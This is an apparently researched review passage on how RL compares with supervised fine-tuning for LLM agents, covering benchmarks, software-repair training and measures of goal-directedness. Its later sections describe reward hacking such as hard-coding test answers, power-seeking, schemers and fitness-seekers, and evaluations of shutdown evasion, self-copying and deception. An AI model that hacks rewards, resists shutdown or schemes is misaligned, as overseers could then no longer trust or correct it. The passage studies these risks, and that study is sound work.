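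Whether a problem counts as "never solved" also depends on the number of attempts. If a model fails 256 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.2% at the 95% confidence level. Given unlimited attempts, a model that gives some probability to every token would eventually write any solution. The boundary of a model's ability is therefore a practical limit that researchers set by choosing how many attempts to allow. For a user, a method that raises the chance of success from one in a million to one in ten has added an ability.

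Average scores can also hide learning. If RL teaches a model to solve three new problems but stops it from solving five it used to solve occasionally, average pass@k falls. Yuan and colleagues call this a "reranking illusion", and argue that new skills are hard to detect on tests full of problems the base model can already solve. Comparing results on individual problems helps. Yue and colleagues did this on AIME, but that test has only 30 problems.

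An ability that appears once in a thousand attempts has little direct value. A user would need about 700 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and would then have to recognise it. A checker that wrongly accepted 1% of bad answers would accept about ten failures for every real success. But the ability can still be valuable in training, since RL can make the rare successes common. High pass@k in a base model therefore suggests what RL may be able to make reliable, at least when training includes enough attempts to find the successes.

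### What it means for an agent with one attempt

Someone who asks an agent to book a flight or email a client can't let it try 100 times and keep the best result. Pass@1 matters most for such tasks, so RL is very useful even if it only makes existing abilities more reliable.

Over a long task, better reliability can also look like a new ability. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed. A base model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes the task about once in 170,000 attempts, so even pass@256 would be close to zero. An RL-trained model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it on 35% of attempts. RL has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but the model now often completes a task that the base model almost never could.

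Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, looked for such an effect in a small search agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Some of their questions need two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question and up to five search rounds per attempt, the original agent solved 77 of 100 such questions, the RL-trained version 81, and a version fine-tuned on demonstrations 73. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do by favouring strategies it already had.

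The evidence for that expansion is weak. The RL-trained agent gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. With a single attempt, it scored slightly lower, at 33.5% compared with 36.3%.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also finds that RL can extend an agent's abilities, mainly by helping it carry out long tasks and recover from errors, and less by improving its individual actions. The advantage can shrink or reverse when the agent is limited to a few steps. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training on whole workflows with checkable results rather than on single tool calls, because practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while practicing those skills separately carried over less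 well.

Variety still matters within a single attempt, because an agent can often retry a step. An agent that can tell when a search or test has failed, and has a 30% chance of success on each try, has an 83% chance of getting past that step within five tries. Retrying doesn't help if the agent has lost the only method that works.

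## How do the two methods compare on multi-step tool-using tasks?

Most of the comparisons so far used problems that a model answers in one go. An agent that fixes software runs a command, reads what the computer prints, and decides what to do next, often dozens of times. In their survey of RL for agents, Zhang and colleagues describe this as a task with many steps, in which each new state depends on the environment as well as on the agent's action:

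$$s_{t+1} \sim P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The survey also divides an agent's output into text and actions. Text doesn't change the environment, while an action fetches information or changes something. An agent can correct a mistake in its reasoning in the next sentence, but it may not be able to recover a file it has deleted. A reward can follow each step, but in many tasks it comes only at the end.

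### One update for a software-repair agent

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters, to repair Python software. Each task gives the agent a bug report and a copy of the software in an isolated environment. The agent can run shell commands, search, edit files, and submit its repair. One round of RL works as follows:

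1. The program picks 300 problems (100 in a later stage), and the current model attempts each of them ten times.
2. A set of tests checks each repair. The reward is 1 if the repair passes and 0 if it doesn't, minus a penalty for taking too many steps.
3. For each problem, the trainer subtracts the average reward of the ten attempts from each attempt's reward and divides by their standard deviation. This gives the attempt's advantage, as in GRPO.
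4. The trainer drops attempts with an advantage of zero and uses the others to update all of the model's parameters.

The penalty grows steadily once an attempt passes a set length. If the penalty started at 40 steps and the limit was 80, a successful 60-step attempt would earn 0.5 instead of 1.

Suppose three of the ten attempts at a problem pass, and none is long enough for a penalty. The average reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 1.53 and each failed one has −0.65. Suppose also that the model starts by reproducing the bug 30% of the time and otherwise edits the code immediately. Three attempts reproduce the bug first, and two of them pass. The other seven edit immediately, and one passes. The advantages add up to +2.40 for reproducing the bug first and −2.40 for editing immediately. If the opening move were a single choice between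 two logits, one step with a learning rate of 1 would raise the probability of reproducing the bug first from 30% to about 41%.

The update applies only to the tokens the model wrote, which are its reasoning and commands. The bug report, file contents and error messages affect what the model does next, but the trainer doesn't make them more or less likely. As in leave-one-out, all the tokens the model wrote in an attempt get the same advantage. Longer attempts affect the update more because the trainer averages over tokens instead of attempts.

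Small changes can disrupt this process. Some developers discard attempts that run out of space, to reduce noise in the rewards. Golubev and colleagues warn that the agent is stuck in a loop in many of these attempts, so discarding them keeps it from learning to avoid loops. In another case, a software upgrade stopped the model from sampling its less likely tokens. Scores rose at first but fell after 5 to 10 rounds, because the update formula only works for attempts sampled from the model's full probability distribution. Performance recovered once the researchers restored the original sampling.

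### SFT, RL and both from the same model

Two other studies tested SFT and RL separately and together. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) used software and command-line tasks. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used several environments, including WebShop, a simulated online shop, and ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed. The first row comes from Golubev and colleagues, the second from *OpenThoughts-Agent*, and the rest from *Early Experience*.

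| Model and test | Demonstrations | Before | SFT only | RL only | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, SWE-bench Verified | 6,548 of its own successes | 11.4 | 20.5 | not tested | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, 100 SWE-bench Verified problems | 10,000 by the model GLM-4.7 | 5.3 | 23.7 | 1.0 | 35.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WebShop | 1,571 by people | 0 | 47.3 | 0.8 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 1,571 by people | 0.8 | 51.6 | 64.8 | 84.4 |
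| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 21,031 recorded actions | 25.0 | 80.5 | 83.6 | 93.8 |

SFT followed by RL did best in every row, but it also involved the most training. None of these studies gave SFT and RL equal compute. In the first row, SFT was a single round of filtered imitation. The original model made ten attempts at each of 7,249 problems, then trained once on the roughly 9% of attempts that passed. The RL stages ran for more than 100 rounds, with at least 1,000 new attempts in each. The result shows that continued practice helped far more than one round of filtering, but it doesn't show how well repeated filtering would have done.

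Part of the improvement in the first row may also come from the test conditions. The last RL stage doubled the number of steps the agent could take, and the final test allowed about twice as much text as the test before it. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 35.7% to 39.0%. On two sets of newer problems, the scores changed from 36.5% to 35.0% and from 31.2% to 31.7%, both within the margin of error.

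RL increased the share of problems that this agent could solve within ten attempts. Pass@10 was 31.0% for the original model, 43.0% after SFT and 58.4% after RL. Ten attempts are too few to rule out that the original model would overtake the RL-trained one if given more. Yue and colleagues found such a crossover in mathematics, where base models often needed far more than ten attempts to catch up.

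RL without SFT gave very uneven results. On WebShop, it barely helped Llama, which never completed a task before training, but it raised Qwen's success rate from 0.8% to 64.8%, higher than SFT achieved. A few initial successes can apparently be enough for RL to work, but they don't guarantee improvement. Qwen3-8B solved 5.3% of the software problems before training and only 1.0% after RL alone. *WebAgent-R1* (2025) found that behavioural cloning before RL was crucial on web tasks.

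RL's benefit also depended heavily on the practice problems. Raoof and colleagues ran RL from the same SFT model on eight different sets of problems. The SFT model averaged 15.1% on three tests, and the eight RL versions averaged between 14.1% and 21.7%. Repeated runs could differ by 2 points, and only two of the eight versions beat the SFT model by more than 2 points. The 35.7% in the table comes from the best of the eight. Its practice problems were short exercises that each required writing a single Python function, yet the agent improved at repairing large software. It had learned to explore briefly, make a change and submit it, whereas before it had often repeated the same thoughts and searches.

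Training on more demonstrations could achieve almost as much as adding RL. Across seven tests, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 27.4% when trained on 100,000 demonstrations and 27.9% when trained on 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 RL problems. The version with more demonstrations scored higher on the full SWE-bench Verified (38.9% versus 31.9%) but lower on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks. The best RL run took about 1,100 GPU-hours, while SFT on 10,000 demonstrations typically took 160 on newer chips.

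*How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) measured compute on small web tasks from the MiniWoB++ collection. The best result from SFT alone took about 11 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations), while SFT followed by RL reached the same score with about 6. Much of the reduction came from switching to RL early. Matching the score with less compute is better evidence for combining the methods than a higher final score after extra training, although these tasks are much simpler than software repair.

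The choice of demonstrations may matter less when RL follows. *PRIOR* (2026) started RL from three SFT models whose accuracy with tools on one test was 79%, 55% and 27%. After RL, all three scored between 83% and 85%. But they did about as well on that test without tools, so it is a poor measure of tool use.

SFT can also limit what RL explores. According to *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026), SFT largely determines which problems an agent can solve within four attempts, and ordinary GRPO makes the agent more reliable on those problems. The paper's method, which samples new tool calls when every attempt that uses a tool fails, increased the number of problems the agent could solve within four attempts.

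RL's lead is smaller when the task is mainly to produce a correct tool call. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) compared the methods on models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. SFT was consistently better on tests resembling the training data, and RL had a modest advantage on other datasets. Both methods had fairly strong information about the right answer in this comparison, whereas in a long repair task, many different sequences of commands can lead to a working program.

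### Training on the results of other actions

A recording of someone booking a flight doesn't show what happens after a wrong click. *Early Experience* adds this information without using a reward. In each situation from the demonstrations, the model proposes several other actions. The program then carries them out and records the results. For example, entering an invalid date might produce an error message. Zhang and colleagues use these records in two ways.

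In implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict the next situation $s'$ from the current situation $s$ and an action $a$, with the usual next-token loss:

$$L = -\sum \log p_\theta(s' \mid s, a)$$

The agent first learns to predict what an action leads to, which resembles the learning by prediction that Sutton favours. It then imitates the demonstrations as usual. For ALFWorld, Zhang and colleagues recorded the results of eight alternatives to each of the 21,031 expert actions. Including the expert actions, they had 189,279 examples for the prediction stage.

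In self-reflection, the model sees the results of the expert's action and of the alternatives and explains why the expert's choice was better. A shopping agent might write that a $15 blue shirt is a better choice than a $30 red one because the customer's budget is $20. SFT then trains the model to write the explanation followed by the expert's action.

The table gives success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. TravelPlanner asks for itineraries that satisfy several constraints, Tau-Bench simulates customer service, and WebArena-Lite uses realistic websites.

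| Test | Imitation only | With world modelling | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| TravelPlanner | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| Tau-Bench | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| WebShop | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods improved on imitation in all eight environments and for all three models tested. World modelling and imitation used the same number of training updates, but trying out the alternatives took extra compute and needed a working environment. However, the agent needed fewer demonstrations. On WebShop, an agent trained with early experience on an eighth of the demonstrations did better than one trained without it on all of them.

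Seeing the results of alternative actions seems to matter. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model on explanations written without trying the alternatives, its WebShop score fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. DPO, with the expert's action as preferred and an alternative as rejected, reached 53.1% before training collapsed.

Early experience also gave RL a better starting point. With the same RL procedure, Llama-3.1-8B reached 91.4% on WebShop when RL started from world modelling and 89.8% when it started from self-reflection, compared with 80.5% from ordinary imitation. However, early experience can't replace the reward, because world modelling teaches an agent what its actions do but not which results are desirable, and self-reflection depends on the expert having chosen well.

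### Training an agent to judge actions

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, argue that self-reflection is still imitation, because the model receives both the explanation and the answer and learns to reproduce them. In their method, ACT, the model sees an expert's action and one of its own alternatives in random order, and is told to pick the better one. It writes its own reasoning, and RL gives it a reward of 1 for picking the expert's action and usually 0.1 for another valid action, and deducts 0.5 if the answer lacks the required tags. The model then learns to act by ordinary imitation, with optional RL on the task afterwards. Once trained, it doesn't compare pairs of actions.

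The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The figures for ALFWorld and WebShop are success rates, and those for ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, are average scores out of 100.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 85.7 | 28.0 | 21.9 |
| Early experience with self-reflection | 86.4 | 30.9 | 22.8 |
| ACT, then imitation | 89.8 | 32.0 | 32.9 |
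| Imitation, then RL | 94.3 | 39.5 | 30.5 |
| ACT, then imitation, then RL | 96.2 | 42.8 | 34.6 |

Liu and colleagues checked whether the extra stage helped only because it added training. Three more passes of imitation left the ScienceWorld score at 22.0, while ACT followed by imitation reached 32.9. But this comparison matched the number of passes through the data, not the compute used. ACT generates eight reasoned responses for each example, so one pass uses much more compute than a pass of imitation.

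Another check used SFT on the same pairs of actions to teach the model the right choice. After the later imitation and RL, this version scored 37.7% on WebShop and 30.1 on ScienceWorld, slightly below the version that skipped the judging stage. So the pairs alone were not enough to produce ACT's gains on these tests. DPO on the pairs came much closer to ACT, with 41.4% and 33.6, which makes it less clear that the judging stage needs RL.

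The advantage over early experience may also depend on the model and the implementation. With another model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Liu and colleagues' version of self-reflection reduced the ALFWorld score from 62.6% to 42.6%. In the original experiments, early experience improved every model on every test.

Liu and colleagues' criticism of imitation also applies partly to ACT. ACT rewards the model for agreeing with the expert, so it would penalise it for preferring an alternative that worked better. They assume that the expert's actions are better on average, which is reasonable when the alternatives come from a much weaker model. ACT may teach an agent to reason about its choices, but only the later RL on the task can show that the expert was wrong.

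### Where imitation holds up

RL needs an environment in which an agent can safely try the same task many times. In the software experiment, each round took 3,000 runs, ten for each of 300 problems. On many real websites, an agent can't reset a task or practise it without consequences. Behavioural cloning needs only recordings, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) notes that it can be enough for simpler tasks.

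Some environments also give no reliable reward. Zhang and colleagues describe a web form that appears to go through, but the agent never learns whether it filled in each field correctly. Even software tests need checking. Golubev and colleagues kept only 7,249 of 21,336 tasks, removing those that were unclear, too complex or faulty. They ran the tests 50 times to find any whose results changed from run to run. A test that passes at random mostly adds noise, but one that accepts a bad repair can teach the agent to exploit the test, as the next section discusses. Demonstrations can contain mistakes too, but a developer can use good ones without an automatic way to score new attempts.

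On very long tasks, an attempt in RL may still earn only one score, while a demonstration provides a target at every step. Raoof and colleagues found that removing demonstrations with fewer than five turns produced better agents, even when the total amount of text stayed the same. They didn't test whether SFT's advantage over RL grows with task length. Imitation also has difficulty with long tasks, because errors can compound.

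Imitation has done best with demonstrations from a stronger agent. Raoof and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 demonstrations by GLM-4.7 and compared it with two models that other teams had trained from Qwen3-32B with RL, each on about 4,500 problems.

| Training of Qwen3-32B | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1 | 7.5 | 22.8 |
| RL, first model | 39.4 | 16.2 | 26.9 |
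| RL, second model | 42.2 | 4.9 | 26.7 |
| SFT on 100,000 demonstrations | 54.0 | 26.2 | 44.8 |

The model trained by imitation did much better, but it learned from a capable agent and had far more data, covering a wider range of tasks. The result shows how much a developer can gain from copying a good agent when one is available, but not that supervised fine-tuning would do better if both methods had the same information or compute.

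However, a stronger agent is not always a better teacher. GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of five candidate teachers on the tests, but the model trained on its demonstrations scored lowest of the five trained models, averaging 11.9% compared with 18.2% for the model taught by GLM-4.7. The choice of tasks made a larger difference. Across 95 task sources, with 10,000 demonstrations from each, scores on the SWE-bench sample ranged from zero to about 32%.

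Adding demonstrations also has limits. When Raoof and colleagues increased their data from about 32,000 demonstrations to 100,000 by recording more attempts at the same tasks, performance stopped improving. It kept improving when they also had a language model rewrite some of the task descriptions to add variety.

### What developers disclose

Developers publish little about how they train their best agents, even when the models are open. Raoof and colleagues point out that DeepSeek released V4's parameters with a paper of more than 50 pages that describes the training data in just two paragraphs.

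*Salesforce Koa* (2026), which describes a model for business tasks, compares SFT and RL from the same version of Nemotron, an open model that had already been through RL. On tool use over several turns, SFT lowered the score from 54.1% to 53.3%, while RL raised it to 59.5%. On a customer-management test that mostly involves one turn, SFT raised the score from 0.84 to 0.88 and RL raised it to 0.86. The two methods were within a point of each other on Tau2-Bench, a test of customer service. Salesforce chose RL because its customers' work usually takes several turns. It trained the final model first on public and synthetic tasks and then on its own tasks.

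This comparison concerns what to do next with a model that has already had RL, and *Salesforce Koa* warns that the result could differ for a model that hasn't. Differences in starting models also complicate comparisons between finished agents. Golubev and colleagues list one 32-billion-parameter agent that imitated a stronger teacher and solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, and another that used RL without a teacher and solved 42.2%. But the RL agent started from a model that already solved 23.0%, while the imitator started from one that solved 14.3% and improved more. Without knowing what data went into the two starting models, nobody can tell how much of either agent's final score came from SFT or RL.

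## Does reinforcement learning make a model more goal-directed?

An agent that completes more tasks after RL may have become more capable, more goal-directed, or both. A more goal-directed agent chooses its actions more consistently for their effect on some outcome. This differs from capability, since a weak chess player may try hard to win and still lose, while a strong model may do a careless job of a task it could do well. The difference matters for safety because many worries about AI concern systems that pursue a goal by means nobody intended, such as deceiving their users or resisting shutdown.

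### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues, who used the example of the mouse and the cheese, call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). To calculate it, a researcher first chooses a utility function $U$, which gives each outcome a score. For every level of success an agent could have, the researcher then finds the most random policy that reaches that level. For a single decision, these policies have the form

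$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a, s]\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a', s]\big)}$$

With $\beta = 0$ the policy chooses at random, and with a larger $\beta$ it chooses the best action more consistently. MEG is the accuracy of the $\beta$ that best predicts the agent's real choices, minus the accuracy of random guessing among the $|A|$ possible actions:

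$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big]$$

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions. One that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always goes left scores zero. The measure gives consistent avoidance the same score as consistent pursuit, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69.

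In the three-action task, the perfect imitator plays A, B and C 70%, 20% and 10% of the time and has a MEG of about 0.04 with respect to success. That small score reflects a slight tendency away from success, since the imitator succeeds 50% of the time and random choice would succeed 57% of the time. A policy trained by RL to always choose C scores 1.10, the maximum for three actions. By this measure, RL made the policy far more goal-directed, but imitating a demonstrator who always chose C would have had the same effect.

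The high score also doesn't show how goal-directed the policy would be in new situations. If someone swapped the success rates of A and C, the score of a policy that kept choosing C would fall from 1.10 to 0.04. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only in the situations where someone measures it, and that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they spend their time in different situations.

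MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal square while wind pushes it towards a cliff. The score fell as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because more policies then reach the goal by accident. The score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. By this measure, any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so they think we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

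MEG also doesn't separate goals from ability, since a clumsy agent that wants the cheese looks much like an indifferent one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared what models achieved with what they could have achieved by making full use of their skills:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{capable}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

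In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had some random error. Everitt and colleagues tested separately how accurately the model could measure a block, then simulated the tower it would build if it always measured with the same care as in that test. Suppose random choice gives a tower of 15 cm and full use of the model's skill gives 17 cm. If the model builds a 16.5 cm tower, it scores 0.75, because it gains 1.5 of the possible 2 cm.

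They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on this and three related tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to full goal-directedness, but most models fell short. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Adding "really go for it" to the instructions helped Gemini 2.0 Flash somewhat, but it still did worse than its measuring skill allowed.

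The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable, but it applies only to the goal in the prompt. If developers also trained a model to keep its answers short, it may be pursuing that goal instead when it measures only once. RL could therefore raise or lower the score depending on the reward, since a penalty for long attempts gives an agent a reason to stop early. Everitt and colleagues did not compare training methods, and they could not test reasoning models systematically because these often made up the environment's responses.

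Both measures rely on behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that a system with unwanted goals might behave well, or fail a test on purpose, if that served those goals. It proposes examining the network's internal representations as well.

### The gap between action and feedback

The main argument that RL produces goals concerns the "feedback gap", the delay between an action and the feedback on it. Next-token training has almost no gap, because it immediately compares each prediction with the real token. A model could in principle make later tokens easier to predict by steering a document towards repetitive text, but next-token training never rewards this, because the model's predictions don't change the recorded document.

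An outcome reward can reinforce an early step because of what happens much later. In the software-repair example, RL made the agent more likely to reproduce the bug first, although nobody rewarded that step directly. The agent can gain more from planning ahead and influencing its surroundings when the delay before the reward is longer and more uncertain.

Whatever its goal, an agent can usually do more to achieve it if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. Researchers call the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones "instrumental convergence". Some AI safety researchers therefore expect RL on long tasks to produce models that seek power. They expect the effect to grow with the share of training that goes to RL, the length of the tasks, and the amount of general problem-solving the tasks require. On this view, current models are still mostly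 imitators, which limits power-seeking for now.

The variety of tasks matters as much as the delay. As with the mouse and the cheese, an agent doesn't have to learn to follow its target unless the target moves during training. Demonstrations with a moving target could teach the same thing, so this part of the argument doesn't depend on reward.

The delay also differs between kinds of RL. An agent that repairs software may act dozens of times before it gets a score, while a model that picks a single tool call gets its score at once. If the argument is right, goal-directedness should differ greatly within RL as well as between RL and imitation. Researchers could test this by training two copies of an agent on the same tasks, rewarding one after each useful step and giving the other the same total reward at the end.

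RL also normally counts reward only within one attempt. An agent that spent an attempt gathering resources for later ones would usually score badly, so training would discourage this behavior. But a goal that extends beyond the attempt could still survive training if it led to the same actions as a goal limited to the attempt.

### Can an imitator have goals?

The contrast between RL and imitation looks weaker when the demonstrators have goals. To predict what a person looking for their keys will do in an unfamiliar house, a model has to represent in some way what the person wants and where they think the keys might be. An imitator needs these representations to succeed in new situations, and if it acts on its predictions, it will search for the keys much as the person would.

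A common reply is that such an imitator gets its goals only from the person it imitates. If the person stops looking for the keys and starts cooking, an assistant that keeps learning from them will change too. It therefore seems to pursue whatever the person wants, and has less reason to protect any particular goal. When it isn't sure what the person would do, it might also ask or wait instead of gathering resources for itself. This reply is stronger for a system that keeps learning than for one with fixed parameters, because a network trained only while the person searched for keys might keep searching after the person had stopped.

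Greater ability makes a person better at achieving their own aims, whereas it makes an imitator better at matching the original person, including that person's limits.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind argue that a highly advanced imitator of humans probably wouldn't take total control over humanity and let it die out. They reason that no human has ever gained such control, and that very few would let humanity die out if they had, so a system that did both would be a very poor imitation of any human.

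They reply to six arguments against this conclusion, most of which involve some part of the imitator taking over its behaviour. In one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that accurate prediction sometimes requires deciding what to think about, so a powerful predictor may contain a part that directs its attention, with accurate prediction as its goal. That part might find that it could predict better if it controlled humanity and used all available resources for prediction.

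Cohen and Hutter answer that this part's actions have only ever affected the computation it belongs to. The simplest explanation that fits this experience is that the effects of its actions end when the computation does. An explanation in which its actions also affect the outside world is more complicated and has no support in its experience, so the part would have no reason to plan a takeover. They add that accurate prediction is a short-term goal, whereas the argument that an agent would seek control is most plausible for long-term goals.

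Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes another argument, which he considers possibly correct. A predictor has to compare many explanations of its data, including one in which intelligent beings in some other world produced the data and will insert a harmful error at a carefully chosen moment. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick our world from a great many others, so a simpler explanation would leave out the beings and have the data come directly from one of those worlds.

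Both replies depend on the predictor preferring simple explanations, which is reasonable for an ideal learner but harder to establish for a trained neural network. The argument also covers only the behavior of a single imitator. A million copies of one person, working much faster than people do, could have an influence no individual has had, even if each copy behaved exactly as the person would.

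Current language-model agents are further from this ideal. They learn from fiction and other models as well as from ordinary human conduct, and most go through RL afterwards. Imitation can also change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. For example, Ren and colleagues' model complied with many more harmful requests after SFT on maths solutions. Cohen and Hutter's argument is about human extinction, so an imitator could have goals, as people do, without contradicting it.

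### Is reward the goal?

RL does not necessarily train a model to pursue reward. The trainer uses the reward to adjust the model's parameters, but the model need not receive the reward as an input or represent it at all. An agent rewarded for collecting coins might come to pursue coins or bright round objects, or it might just repeat movements that usually led to coins. All of these behaviors could earn the same reward in training.

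Some RL systems pursue a score more literally. AlphaZero, for example, searches for moves that lead to positions its network rates highly. A language model trained by policy gradients has no such search built in, though a simple training rule can still produce a network that plans.

Reward hacking is when a model earns reward in a way its developers didn't intend. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an RL agent learned to go round in circles hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race. Ordinary selection can explain such behaviour, so it doesn't necessarily show that the model wants reward. Suppose actions A and B in the three-action task are honest ways to repair a program, while C writes the tests' expected answers into the code. C passes 90% of the time, so the calculations are the same as before, and RL moves the model towards always cheating.

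Filtered imitation has the same weakness because it also makes C more common, while plain imitation does not. The problem therefore comes from selecting attempts with a faulty test, whether or not the method counts as RL. A model that cheats on one kind of test may have learned only a habit. Looking for a new weakness in each new test would be much better evidence of a goal.

Training a model on its own new attempts makes reward hacking more likely. Karpathy's example of a model that got perfect scores for strings like "dhdhdhdh" depended on the model producing unusual text while a judge scored it. RL can also use a fixed set of recorded attempts, and some of these "offline" methods work surprisingly well even when the reward is wrong, because they avoid actions that are rare in the recordings. This suggests that researchers have blamed reward for problems that come partly from letting the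 model explore. But exploration also lets RL discover strategies that nobody demonstrated, so a developer who restricts it may lose much of the benefit of RL.

### Fitness-seekers

A model could also come to pursue reward itself, or something close to it. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a family of goals that would all lead to behaviour that training favours. One model might seek the highest reward for the current attempt, and another the highest return for its current action. A third might try to influence how the AI behaves after deployment, even if this meant giving up reward now.

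The first two differ when rewards arrive at several points. The return that reinforces an action at time $t$ is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose a model can get a reward of 5 immediately or 6 two steps later. A model whose goal is the largest total reward for the attempt will wait for the 6. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the later reward adds only 4.86 to the action's return, so a model whose goal is to maximize that return will take the 5. When the only reward comes at the end and $\gamma = 1$, as is common for language models, the two models behave identically and get the same training scores. Redwood Research argues that the model focused on the action's return would probably be less dangerous, because one action is rarely enough to seize control of anything.

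These goals are plausible because each is simple and works across all training tasks. A "schemer", by contrast, behaves well in training only to gain influence that it can use to achieve some other long-term goal. This needs an extra step of reasoning, which might disappear if the model never had a use for it in training.

Developers could look for reward-seeking with an "honest test", offering the model real control over its own training in an isolated system. A model that cared only about current reward should set its reward to the maximum if it believed the offer. However, developers who trained against this behaviour might get a model that distrusts such offers or hides a desire for influence. Redwood Research sees signs of something like reward-seeking in some current models but considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. It treats fixed habits, such as hard-coding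 the answers to faulty tests, as a separate and probably less dangerous problem.

### Following one model through training

Comparing finished models is a poor way to test whether RL makes models more goal-directed, because models from different companies differ in size, data and safety training as well as in how much RL they had. The labels "RL-trained" and "trained on human feedback" also overlap, since developers often use RL to train on human feedback.

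Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, instead tested one model at successive stages of its training. The model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, is an open reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers released versions saved after SFT, after DPO, and at many points during RL with checkable rewards. Each version answered the same 76 questions from InstrumentalEval, a test that describes situations in which an AI might evade shutdown, hack a computer, copy itself, hide unwanted behaviour, pretend to share its developers' aims, or deceive someone. GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained reasoning of this kind. The table shows some of the results.

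| Stage | Answers with instrumental reasoning | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After DPO | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RL, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| RL, step 600 | 31.6% | 22.4–43.4% |
| RL, step 1,375 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0% |
| Final version | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

The rate rose early in training and then fell well below its level after SFT. Much of the rise came before RL began, during DPO, in which the model learns from fixed comparisons and generates no new attempts. From the start of RL, the rate fell by 26 percentage points. In a larger version of the model, with 32 billion parameters, the rate fell from 35.5% after SFT to 22.4% at the end of training. These results count against the claim that more RL always leads to more instrumental reasoning.

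The fall between SFT and the final version is unlikely to be chance, since thirteen answers lost their instrumental reasoning and only three gained it. The paper gives different p-values in its abstract and main text, but all are below 0.05. The peak at step 200 is less certain, because it is the highest of 13 intermediate measurements. Labels from a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, also matched GPT-4o's on only 55% of the answers at step 200, compared with 88% of the final model's. Alparslan and colleagues found that the harmful wording of some questions didn't explain the trend.

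The test limited every answer to 1,024 tokens. Reasoning models often write more than that, and RL can make their answers longer, so later versions may have been more likely to be cut off before the part the judge was looking for. The stages also used different data, and no copy of the model continued with SFT for comparison. Even without these problems, the result would be weak evidence about the feedback gap, because training on questions with checkable answers involves much shorter delays than training an agent on long tasks.

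The prompt may affect the results more than the training does. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) gave the same test to several versions of Qwen3. One short addition to the prompt told the model to put finishing its task first and preserve its ability to act. Another told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. The table gives the share of usable answers that GPT-5.2 labelled as instrumental.

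| Qwen3 model | Prompt encourages it | Prompt discourages it |
|---|---|---|
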